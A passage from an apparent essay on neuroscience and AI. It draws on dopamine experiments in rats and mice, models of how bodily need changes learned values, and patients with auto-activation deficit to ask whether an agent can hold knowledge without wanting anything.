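Rats can also use such a link to anticipate harm. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, presented rats with a tone and a flashing light, one after the other, eight times. The next day they gave the rats a mild shock after whichever of the two had come second. The rats later froze at the one that had come first, although no shock had ever followed it. Control rats that received the tone and light separately, or the light and shock separately, froze much less, so the fear depended on both links. It made no difference whether the rats had previously received food in the chamber.

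The same association can lead one rat to go to a food cup and another to freeze, so it is not tied to either motive. We would expect this if the brain, like the route planner, keeps its table of what leads to what separate from its scores.

### The mice that knew where the food was

Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, used a T-maze with food in one arm to look for latent learning in mice with a mutation that prevented them from making dopamine. Mutant mice given L-dopa did about as well as normal mice, so growing up with the mutation had not destroyed their ability to do the task. In the main experiment, the researchers gave mice saline, caffeine or L-dopa before training.

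The mice on caffeine had virtually no dopamine in their brains. They chose between the arms at random but ate all the food when they happened to choose correctly, so they appeared to like the food without having learned where it was. The next day the researchers gave them L-dopa, and they favoured the correct arm from the first trial. Berridge (2006), in *The debate over dopamine’s role in reward*, points out that they must have been relying on what they had learned the day before, because they had never been in the maze with dopamine. They also chose as well as mice that had trained on L-dopa. This matches Tolman and Honzik's result, except that the learning was revealed by a drug rather than by introducing food late.

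The caffeine was necessary because mice without dopamine hardly move or eat. A mouse that stays at the foot of the T never finds out which arm holds the food, so a later failure to choose correctly wouldn't show whether it can learn. Caffeine gets these mice moving by blocking receptors for another chemical, adenosine.

This evidence is limited because the researchers had to supply the exploration that the mice would not do themselves, and because caffeine may replace some of dopamine's effects. The adenosine receptors it acts on are common on striatal neurons that carry dopamine receptors. Caffeine probably does not replace dopamine as a teaching signal, though, because a drug that acts steadily for hours cannot easily reproduce brief bursts of dopamine timed to each surprise.

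Dopamine may also have helped the T-maze mice retain what they learned. Mice like these need L-dopa almost every day to survive, and in their later lever experiment Robinson and colleagues gave it several hours after each session. If the T-maze mice received it on the same schedule, they had dopamine while their memories were settling. Berridge cites studies in which dopamine drugs altered what animals retained, but those drugs acted soon after training, so L-dopa given hours later seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

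Other tests support the T-maze result. Mice without dopamine have learned an escape task in water. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports that they also came to prefer a chamber where they had received morphine, although this test again required a procedure that allowed the animals to explore. Extra dopamine does not seem to speed up learning either. Berridge reports that high-dopamine mutants were no quicker than normal mice to learn to press a lever or approach a food dish. He suggests that dopamine neurons may resemble the nerve to a dog's salivary gland. After Pavlov's training, the nerve fires at the bell, but the learning happened elsewhere and the nerve only makes the dog salivate.

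In the lever experiment, by contrast, the five mice that had spent twelve sessions on caffeine took several days to prefer the working lever once they received L-dopa, whereas the T-maze mice had chosen the correct arm at once. They were somewhat faster than beginners, but learned much as if they were doing the task for the first time.

Mice on L-dopa pressed the lever and reached the food within five seconds, whereas mice on caffeine pressed it, roamed around the chamber and came across the pellet later. This delay grew over the twelve sessions, and the researchers suggest it may have been too long for the mice on caffeine to connect the press with the food. If so, weak motivation prevented learning indirectly, by delaying the reward. Delay would have interfered less with learning in the T-maze, where the food stayed in the same arm however slowly the mouse got to it.

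### Evidence that dopamine helps build the map

*Dopamine dependency for acquisition and performance of Pavlovian conditioned response*, by Darvas, Wunsch and colleagues, reports that mice with about 5% of the normal amount of dopamine in the striatum were severely impaired at learning to approach when a cue signalled food. L-dopa helped them learn. Once they had learned the response on L-dopa, they continued to make it without the drug, and it faded only gradually over later sessions. Since they could still perform for a while with very little dopamine, it is harder to explain their original failure by saying that they knew what the cue meant and lacked the motivation to move, and that this alone was the problem. The response was mostly goal-tracking, which other researchers had found rats could acquire while a drug blocked their dopamine.

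These experiments all involve food. A harder case for the independence of knowledge comes from a 2017 study by Melissa Sharpe and colleagues, which Roughley's group took as a starting point. It relies on *blocking*, the tendency of animals to learn little about a cue that tells them nothing new. A simple learning rule shows why this happens. Let T be how strongly the cues now present predict some event X. Each time X follows, T changes by

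T ← T + η(1 − T),

where η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is a prediction error about what happens, with no reference to how good it is. With η at 0.2, sixteen pairings of cue A with X bring T to 0.97. If a new cue C then appears together with A, X is hardly a surprise, and there is only 0.03 left for C to gain.

Sharpe's rats received sixteen such pairings on the first day, and on the second day A and C appeared together before X. As X began, the researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons for two seconds. Later they taught the rats that X led to sugar pellets. The rats then went to the food cup when C appeared, although C had never come before food. They went less often for D, which had the same history except that the light came two or three minutes after the trial. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, treated C and D alike. When the researchers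 made the pellets nauseating, rats responded less to C, so C had made them expect those particular pellets. A follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, found that the stimulation could restore this kind of learning without giving the cue any value of its own.

In another experiment, Sharpe's group silenced the dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds, just as one neutral cue ended and the next began. This impaired the rats' learning of the link between the cues. A lack of exploration can't explain the result, because the cues arrived regardless of what the rats did.

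Later tests have given mixed results. Roughley and colleagues injected 91 rats with saline or with a drug that blocked one of the two main families of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2, before the tone and light came on. Blocking either family impaired learning, and small doses impaired it as much as large ones, so dopamine may need to be present for this learning without determining how much an animal learns. Yet a drug that blocks both families had no effect in 56 other rats, which is surprising because blocking both should do at least as much damage. This result also challenges the view that such learning needs motivation, because in related work the same dose made animals work much less for rewards while leaving their movement intact.

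Fry, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Devaluing memories of reward*, found a role for dopamine in learning about something absent. Mice first learned that a sound meant sugar water. Then they heard the sound alone and received an injection that made them ill. When they were given sugar water again, their pattern of licking suggested that they found it less palatable, although they had never been ill after drinking it. Apparently, the sound had reminded them of the taste strongly enough for them to associate that taste with illness. Silencing dopamine neurons while the mice heard the sound disrupted this effect, and stimulating those neurons strengthened it. The rats in the 1998 study also learned to associate a drink with illness, and gaped at it afterward, but they had tasted the drink before becoming ill. Dopamine may matter more when the animal has to recall one of the two things it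 is associating.

These results count against Berridge's conclusion that dopamine is generally unnecessary for learning. They are weaker evidence against the idea that an animal can learn without a motive, because dopamine does more than motivate. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka review evidence that some dopamine neurons respond to events that are merely alerting, and propose that there are several types of these neurons with different jobs. Sharpe's rats had nothing to gain from knowing that one cue followed another. If a burst of dopamine helped them learn this, it was acting as a signal of surprise. The rule above depends on surprise and has no term for wanting.

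The experiments also remove dopamine in different ways. The T-maze mice had lacked it since before birth, except when given L-dopa, and their brains may have developed other ways to learn. Sharpe's rats had normal brains and lost dopamine only briefly. Their brains may have processed the sudden drop as a signal that nothing surprising had happened. Animals could therefore be able to learn without dopamine even if briefly interrupting it stops them from learning.

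### Who does the exploring

There is good evidence that an animal can hold knowledge without a motive to use it. The maze rats knew the way before there was food, and the caffeinated mice knew which arm to choose while still choosing at random. But it is doubtful whether any animal that has to move to find things out could gather that knowledge without motives.

The difference shows up even in a learner that does nothing except count. Such a learner can estimate its world-model as

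T(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a in situation s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that s′ followed. Its wants appear nowhere in the fraction, but they largely determine both counts. Take two roads, each of which is really jammed on half of all mornings. A driver who has used one of them a hundred times will have an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the same driver has tried the other four times, the standard error is 25 points. For a road the driver has never tried, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

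Wanting something can make a world-model worse as well as better. A rat that finds food in a maze every day has less and less reason to enter the dead ends, so it may never notice if one of them becomes a short cut. Curiosity, the desire to find something out whether or not it is useful yet, leads an animal to try actions it has rarely taken. But curiosity is itself a motive, since an animal that explores in order to know more is pursuing a goal. Choosing what to think about may also require a motive.

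Sensory preconditioning avoids this problem because the experimenter decides what happens and when. The rat only has to notice the tone and the light. A program that learns from a fixed dataset is in a similar position. The phone app can likewise learn driving times from the recorded journeys of people who wanted to get to work or to the hospital, without itself wanting to go anywhere. The disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also learn from data it did not collect itself.

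The recorded journeys still reflect what the drivers wanted. They cover the commuter routes thoroughly but contain little data on a back road that nobody had reason to use, even if it may be the best way to the hospital when the bridge is closed. If drivers take the ring road only when the bridge is jammed, the records will cover it only on the worst mornings and make it look slower than it is on an ordinary day. A learner that could act would try the ring road on a quiet day. The app gets that data only if a driver happens to make the trip or an engineer notices the gap and sends a car.

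## How need and value turn knowledge into a goal

A rat that knows where a path leads still needs a reason to take it. Tolman and Honzik's rats got one when they found food in the maze. A change in the body can also provide a reason, since the same food is worth more to a hungry animal. In the 1980s the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested, as Berridge recounts, that hunger increases both the pull of food cues and the pleasure of eating. If so, a new need might turn old knowledge into a goal at once, before the animal could learn from experience that what it knows about would now benefit it. This happens in some experiments with rats but not in others.

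### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

The most striking success comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.) They implanted thin tubes in the cheeks of 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, a solution three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was paired with sugar water, and a third lever was paired with nothing. The rats had no control over any of this. They soon began to approach and nibble the sugar lever, and they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

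After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected two drugs that set off the brain's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

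None of the rats had tasted the salt solution in the new state, so they could not have learned that they would now enjoy it. When they tasted it later that day, they made 40 times as many pleasure reactions as before. Over the next few days, they had free access to salt and their bodies recovered. The lever then became partly repellent again, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

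The model-free rule that the driver used on the way to the hospital cannot produce this attraction. Suppose a rat has stored only a value of −1.3 for the salt lever. When the lever appears and no salt follows, the prediction error is +1.3, and at a learning rate of 0.2 the stored value rises to −1.04. More trials without salt bring the value closer to zero but never above it, yet the rats were attracted before the first such trial had ended. They must have remembered that the lever predicted saltiness, not only that it predicted something bad. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats' brains immediately revalued a sensory memory. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that researchers had studied the difference between stored values and simulated consequences mostly in the actions animals choose, and much less in their reactions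 to cues.

There are some reasons for caution. The rats had already learned to treat one metal lever as attractive, which may have made it easier to see another that way. They may also have been slightly short of salt at some point and noticed that salty food was good, though they would then have had to generalise from that faint experience to a revolting one. The experiment shows that a need can immediately give a known cue incentive salience, but not that it can direct a sequence of actions, since chewing a metal lever is not a plan for getting salt.

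### Changing the sign of a stored value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes, based on an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. Neurons in the ventral pallidum fired at the tone for sugar but not at the tone for salt. Once the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as vigorously at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

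The formula starts from *temporal-difference learning*, the name for learning from reward prediction errors. Once learning is complete, these errors are zero on average, so

V(s) = r + γV(s′).

A cue is worth the reward that goes with it plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Zhang and colleagues keep these learned values fixed and let the state of the body alter r at the moment the animal meets the cue:

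Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′).

Here κ is a positive number that represents the current bodily state. It equals 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning, rises above 1 with appetite, and falls below 1 when the animal has had enough. The altered reward r̃ is either κr or r + log κ. When κ is 1, both versions give the ordinary learned value.

In their simulation of an unpleasant taste, the learned value falls towards −1.3, and then κ changes. The two versions give very different results (the logarithm is the natural one):

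| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.3) | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.20 | +0.09 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

Multiplying makes the salt more repellent as the rat's need for it grows, which is absurd, and no positive multiplier can make the salt's negative value positive. Adding log κ makes the value positive once κ exceeds e^1.3, or about 3.7.

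A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it reverses the order of similar tastes. If three strengths of salt solution have values of −0.4, −0.8 and −1.3, multiplying by −1 makes the nastiest solution the best, at +1.3. Adding log 5 gives +1.21, +0.81 and +0.31, so the mildest stays the best. They think the second result is closer to what happens when an animal's tastes change. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which describes a later model of salt appetite, also cites evidence that taste and need combine by addition.

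The additive version also has a problem. If the rat added log 5 to the value of every cue, the third lever, with a learned value of zero, would rise to +1.61 and become much more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making κ specific to each appetite and to the cues for whatever satisfies it. But then the brain must have some record of which cues go with salt, and a stored value of −1.3 doesn't include that. The formula also doesn't predict how large κ should be, so it describes the change of sign without fully explaining it.

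### Separate accounts for salt and sugar

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, supply the missing record by having the animal learn a separate value for each type of reward. The total value of a cue is then

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ is how much of reward i the cue predicts and mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the sugar lever one unit of sugar. A healthy rat might have a weight of −1 for salt and +1 for sugar, which makes the salt lever worth −1 and the sugar lever +1. When the rat runs short of salt, the weight for salt changes to +1, and both levers become attractive. The rat has relearned nothing. In Millidge and colleagues' simulations, this method reproduced the behaviour of Robinson and Berridge's rats, and ordinary temporal-difference learning did not.

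This explanation doesn't require planning. The simulated rat represents only how much salt to expect in total, not that the lever comes before the salt. So the salt experiment is evidence that animals store what a cue predicts separately from what it is worth, but weak evidence that they simulate the future. The explanation does assume that the brain is built to track salt separately, which is plausible because animals can die without salt. The neural evidence is thin. In recordings from a single monkey, 7 of 19 dopamine neurons responded differently depending on whether a picture predicted juice or banana.

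The weights could come from the body's distance from its ideal state. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) score a bodily state S against the ideal S* as −½(S − S*)². The slope is m = S* − S, so a small dose r of a nutrient is worth about mr. If the ideal salt level is 10 and the animal is at 8, a small dose is worth about 2r. At 11, it is worth about −r. Multiplication can now change the sign because r is an amount of salt, not a memory of how nasty it tasted. The strongest solution then becomes the best one for a depleted animal, which is the reversed order that Zhang and colleagues disliked. The lever experiment can't settle the matter because it used only one strength of salt.

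Need may also affect what an animal learns. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss experiments by Cone and colleagues in which rats learned a cue for salt while their salt levels were normal. When the rats later became depleted, their dopamine rose in response to the salt but not to the cue, as if they had learned nothing about the cue. This counts against treating the salt lever as an example of how brains generally work. The results may have differed because Robinson and Berridge's rats had found the salt solution revolting, which gave them a strong motive to learn what predicted it. They would then have learned about the lever to avoid salt, and later used the same knowledge to approach it.

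Meeting a need can also quickly reduce the value of what satisfies it. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt solution into rats' mouths, which prompted appetitive behaviour only in salt-depleted rats. As these rats took in enough salt to meet their need, their dopamine responses fell abruptly, just before their behaviour changed.

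### Thirsty rats that do not work for a drink

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats are much slower to adjust when they have to work for something. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats knew which action produced the drink, but they did not favour it unless they had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before. An animal has to consume something in a given state to learn how good it is in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this process *incentive learning*.

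Hunger works in much the same way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for foods they had never eaten. Making the rats hungry led them to press more only if they had already tried those foods while hungry. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice, and Burton and Balleine list similar findings for warmth and sex. They also cite a study in which food-deprived rat pups looked for food only if they had eaten while hungry before. Evolution evidently supplies some values, such as the badness of pain, but *On the origin of the reward function* notes that animals learn a good deal about which states make an outcome desirable.

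Incentive learning complicates the usual test of whether an animal is pursuing a goal. In an *outcome devaluation* test, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. When they return the rat to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn from new results. If the rat presses less, it is combining its knowledge of what the lever does with what the food is now worth. If it presses as much as before, researchers usually conclude that it is acting from habit.

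That conclusion is not always safe. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) found the expected persistence in rats with extensive training, but also at the start of training, before a habit should have had time to form. A rat may also be pursuing the food as a goal without yet knowing that the food has lost its value. Dickinson gave an example from a holiday in Sicily, when he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had acquired an aversion to watermelon, but his plans did not yet take it into account.

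### How far a need can reach

The salt rats adjusted at once and the thirsty rats did not. Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to what each group had learned. In their account, a cue connects directly to the brain systems for hunger, thirst and similar needs. The result of an action connects to those systems only through the emotional response to consuming it, so the animal has to taste the result again when its needs change.

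Another explanation is that the brain makes both short-range and long-range forecasts. Short-range forecasts predict bodily events such as a salty taste in the next few seconds. They feed into innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which treat salt as good when the body lacks it. Long-range forecasts predict overall value, but they depend on what has turned out well in the past. The salt lever stayed out until the taste arrived, so the short-range forecast was active and the innate circuit could respond to it. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap before it could drink. At the lever, the drink was too far off for the short-range forecast, and the long-range forecast couldn't help because the rat had never had sugar water while thirsty.

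Balleine's 1992 experiment offers some support for this. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go through the flap to the food. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. The change in hunger immediately affected the last step before eating but not the earlier one. The smell of food at the flap might explain this difference, but later experiments also found that incentive learning mattered less for actions closer to the reward.

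Zhang and colleagues' formula has a similar property, because κ changes only r, the reward tied directly to the present cue. If two cues appear in sequence before sugar, the earlier is worth γr whatever the bodily state, and the later is worth κr. With r at 1, γ at 0.9 and κ at 2, the values are 0.9 and 2. When experimenters heightened rats' motivation with amphetamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum did increase their firing most at the later cue.

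A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas counts against the idea that salt is a special case. Some rats had pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water free, while others had pressed for plain water and received salt water free. When they later became short of salt, both groups pressed equally often. The need for salt made them more active in a place where they had tasted it, but it did not direct them to the action that had produced it.

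It is hard to choose between the two explanations. Opening a flap is an action, which seems to favour the explanation based on distance. But a rat may approach a food dispenser much as it approaches any cue for food, which fits Burton and Balleine's account equally well. On both accounts, an animal can have a need and know how to satisfy it without need and knowledge combining into a goal.

### One network, many needs

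A programmer can make the connection directly, by giving a network its current needs as an input. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, did this with the kind of stored value that the model-free driver used. Their network estimates Q(s, a, μ), the value of taking action a in situation s given a list of needs μ. The prediction error becomes

δ = μ·r + γ max Q(s′, a′, μ′) − Q(s, a, μ),

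where r lists the amount of each resource available and μ·r weights each amount by the need for it.

In the first task, an agent moves around four rooms that offer water, food, sleep and play. Entering a room reduces the need for its resource to zero, while the other needs grow by one at each step up to a maximum. If the maximum is high, the best strategy is to go round all four rooms, spending three steps in each. The agent then collects rewards of 9, 0 and 1 in every room, an average of 3.33 per step, while alternating between two neighbouring rooms yields 1 per step. If needs cannot rise above 1, alternating is better, because the full circuit then yields only 0.67 per step.

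A single network learned these strategies and switched between them as soon as the researchers changed the maximum, with no change to its connections. It had trained on maximums from 1 to 10. When they set the maximum to 15, it circled through all four rooms but stayed longer in one, and earned slightly more than it would have on the ordinary route.

Another network found routes between ten cities. Its input marked three of them as targets, and reaching a target removed the mark. It took the shortest possible route in 82% of tests, and on average its routes were 3% longer than the shortest possible. Changing the marks sent it to a different set of cities.

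These networks, like the salt rats, show that one body of knowledge can serve different and even opposite goals, so a system can store what it knows separately from what it is trying to achieve. Neither the networks nor the rats show that a system can choose without any value signal. In the city task, the run ends when the last mark disappears, because there is nowhere left to go. If Millidge and colleagues' simulated rat had a weight of zero for both salt and sugar, it would still record which lever predicted salt, but it would assign no value to either lever. It could only choose at random, as the caffeinated mice did in the T-maze.

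The networks acquired their knowledge while pursuing goals. They learned from rewards for satisfying needs, and information about those needs helped them learn. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained 41 networks that received the same rewards but no information about their needs. Most of these learned only to alternate between two rooms, and just one found the full circuit. For high maximums, some did worse than an agent moving at random.

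### Preferences written as expectations

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, challenges the idea that knowledge and value are separate ingredients. In this theory an agent has a model of the world that includes expectations about what it will experience, and it acts to make those expectations come true. It wants warmth in the sense that it expects to be warm and finds cold surprising. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, explain how to translate ordinary preferences into these terms. If U(o) is how much the agent likes outcome o, the probability it assigns to that outcome is

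P(o) = e^U(o) / Σ e^U(o′),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes o′. The surprise of an outcome is −log P(o).

Suppose a rat can either taste salt, which has a value of −1.3, or taste nothing, which has a value of 0. It expects to taste salt with a probability of 0.21, so the surprise is 1.54 if it tastes salt and 0.24 if it tastes nothing. The difference in surprise, 1.3, equals the difference in value. If a need for salt raises salt's value to +0.31, the probability rises to 0.58, and the rat acts as though it expected to taste salt more often than not.

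The theory keeps the value signal but moves it into the model. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reward can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference, and vice versa. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) argue that *expected free energy*, the quantity these agents minimise when choosing actions, can be treated as a value with its sign reversed. The model's knowledge of which situations produce which outcomes remains a separate term, so a programmer can change the preferences without changing that knowledge.

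The two approaches do differ in what they recommend. An agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state. An active inference agent tries to match its expectations, so the depleted rat would aim to taste salt about 58% of the time. Expected free energy also favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a simple game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. The active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, as did one type of reinforcement learner, while a simple model-free learner did not seek information. An agent with no preference about where it ends up can therefore still choose systematically, but it does so by ranking actions by how much they will teach it, which makes learning its goal.

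Such an agent may develop other preferences. Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from experience, and the agents came to prefer the outcomes they usually reached, which could include ones that a conventional reward would have penalised.

Burton and Balleine find active inference unconvincing as a general theory of behaviour because changes in need affect cues, deliberate actions and habits so differently. For example, if thirst simply made a rat expect to drink, the thirsty rats should have gone straight to whichever action produced the sugar water. A defender of active inference could reply that the rats' model did not yet include that sugar water relieves thirst. That is reasonable, but Dickinson and Balleine had already reached the same conclusion without describing thirst as an expectation.

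## Patients who can think when asked but start nothing

The thirsty rats knew which action would get them the drink, but thirst did not prompt them to take it until they had tasted the drink while thirsty. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia almost never act on a need, even when they know how to meet it. *Drowning Mr. M*, in Scientific American, describes one of them. He dived into his pool on a hot day, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would bring him up, but he did not kick until his daughter jumped in to save him. Within weeks he was spending whole days in bed without getting bored, and his family had to tell him to eat, dress and shower. Doctors found two large tumours in his brain, the larger one pressing on his basal ganglia.

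Patients with *auto-activation deficit* no longer start thoughts or actions on their own, but they can often think and act when someone prompts them. If they remain intelligent but no longer want anything, they are the closest natural example of a planner without wants. The evidence supports that description fairly well for short tasks that someone else sets, but much less well for longer ones.

### Blank between questions

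The neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first cases in Paris. Laplane, Widlocher and colleagues (1981), in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis*, reported on a previously healthy young man who fell ill after a wasp sting. A scan showed dead tissue on both sides of the brain, in the striatum and in the *globus pallidus*, the structure through which the basal ganglia send most of their signals. His intellect was almost normal and he was not anxious, but his mind seemed empty. Laplane's group suggested that he had lost a system that normally starts mental activity. Their second patient, who had carbon monoxide poisoning, was completely inactive but acted properly on command.

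Both patients also had compulsions. One of them had to keep counting until the total was a multiple of nine. So these people do start some things unprompted, but not for any purpose of their own. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, treats the compulsions as inessential to the diagnosis.

In 1984 Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille described three more victims of carbon monoxide, whose cases Habib retells. The parents of one, a 19-year-old woman, left her on a bench in their village square one morning for a short rest, and after sunset she was still there. Another time they found her badly sunburnt on a beach. She had lain down under an umbrella and stayed where she was when the shadow moved. In Scientific American's account of what seems to be the same case, she felt the heat but did not try to get out of it. Ali-Chérif's patients did not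 carry out even their simplest habits unless asked, and they tended to stop partway through, but with enough encouragement they did everything correctly.

Habib's best-known patient was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. Habib followed him for more than seven years and saw no change. The professor still did some of his teaching, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. He had no appetite and ate on principle. In the consulting room he would sit silent and motionless for as long as the neurologist did, then answer the first question briefly and very appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always replied, "no idea, no question, no thought at all". His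 memory was intact, his concentration normal and his general intelligence high.

A retired police officer with similar strokes did not ask for food even after a day without it. When food came, he seemed as satisfied eating dishes he used to dislike as eating his old favourites. He too reported a striking absence of thoughts.

Habib and his colleague Michel Poncet called the condition *athymhormia*, a word two French psychiatrists coined in 1922 from the Greek for mood and impulse. Other neurologists call it "loss of psychic self-activation" or "psychic akinesia". The names reflect a disagreement about the cause. Laplane thought the patients had lost a general activating system, without which the frontal cortex stays inactive. Habib thinks they have lost the connection through which emotion leads to action.

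The syndrome can look like depression, but depressed people tend to brood, while most of these patients report neither sadness nor dark thoughts. They can still judge that something is bad. A 70-year-old teacher whose nephew had died called the death tragic, but said that it would once have been devastating and was now not such a big deal.

Some of these patients can still produce thoughts that nobody asked for. *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) examined what patients reported when woken from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Some whose minds were blank by day described dreams, according to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013). Their brains could still generate a sequence of events, at least while they slept.

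### Valuing money without squeezing harder

If patients can still tell good from bad, the problem may be in turning judgment into action. Schmidt, d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested this in thirteen patients with damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. In one task, the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the patients squeezed to win money, and their winnings depended on the sum at stake and how hard they squeezed. Meanwhile, sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that accompanies emotional arousal. The comparison group was thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it.

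Both groups varied their force equally well when instructed to, and their skin responded to the money in the same way. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not.

In the money task, a person sees the sum, values it, decides how much effort it deserves and squeezes. The skin responses suggest that the patients valued the money, and the instructed squeezes show that they could produce whatever force they aimed for. That leaves the step where the value of an outcome sets the effort. An instruction skips this step because it specifies the effort directly. In the earlier experiment, *How the brain translates money into force*, healthy people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report the amount. In Schmidt's patients, by contrast, the money affected their skin responses but not their grip.

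The result is harder to interpret because "normal" here means no different from people with Parkinson's disease, who are often apathetic themselves. With thirteen people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference. Skin conductance is a rough measure too, because a large sum could be arousing without being attractive. However, the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for more money despite their shortage of dopamine, so in this task, at least, damage to the structures that dopamine acts on did more harm than the shortage.

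The experiment also explains less about the woman on the beach than it seems to. The researchers asked everyone to squeeze, so the patients never had to decide to start. They failed to adjust their effort to the reward, but a person with that problem could still get out of the sun.

Another case comes closer to separating wanting from acting. In *Emotional and Motivational Changes After Bilateral Lesions of the Globus Pallidus*, Vijayaraghavan, Vaidya and colleagues (2008) studied PJ, a 44-year-old man who had lost interest in things and said he could not feel. He and 30 other men looked at pictures, rated them, and pressed keys to control how long each one stayed on the screen. PJ's ratings of how much he liked and wanted the pleasant pictures were normal, but he either kept them on the screen for less time than the other men did or pressed nothing at all. He had the cognitive desire, but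 it had little effect on what he did. The researchers suggest that he was actively withdrawing from things he liked, since a lack of drive alone would not give him a reason to cut short a picture he enjoyed.

### A drug that brought the interest back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with a milder form of the problem. KD, who was 41, had suffered strokes in the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides. His IQ and movement were normal, but he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving house he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

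The researchers gave him a game in which a red light turned amber and then green, and he had to move his eyes to a target as soon as it was green. A movement made t milliseconds after the green light earned

R = 150 × e^(−t/100) pence,

and a movement before it cost 10 pence. Someone who waits for the green light and reacts after 250 milliseconds earns about 12 pence. Someone who sets off during amber and arrives 63 milliseconds after the green light, as healthy volunteers often did, earns about 80. Even if half of these early starts come too soon, they bring in about 35 pence on average, so it pays to gamble. The instructions were only to make as much money as possible, and players had to discover the gamble for themselves. Volunteers made 42% of their movements early. KD made 8%, and did not improve with practice.

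In a simpler game without penalties, volunteers took 206 milliseconds to move their eyes towards the rewarded side and 219 towards the unrewarded side. KD showed almost no difference, taking 235 and 236 milliseconds. An hour after a single dose of L-dopa, he took 211 milliseconds towards the rewarded side and 238 towards the other. His early movements in the traffic-light game rose from 14% to 43% over the same session. Both effects faded when he stopped the drug. He later took ropinirole, which stimulates dopamine receptors directly, and earned as much per trial as the best of the volunteers. He also became more talkative and found a job.

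KD seems to have been able to look for work all along and to have lacked only the motivation. He recovered on the drug and relapsed without it, so practice is unlikely to explain his improvement, although the researchers gave a placebo only to the healthy volunteers. But the drug may have improved his planning as well as his interest, since Wunderlich and colleagues found that raising dopamine makes healthy people plan more.

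### Recoveries in opposite directions
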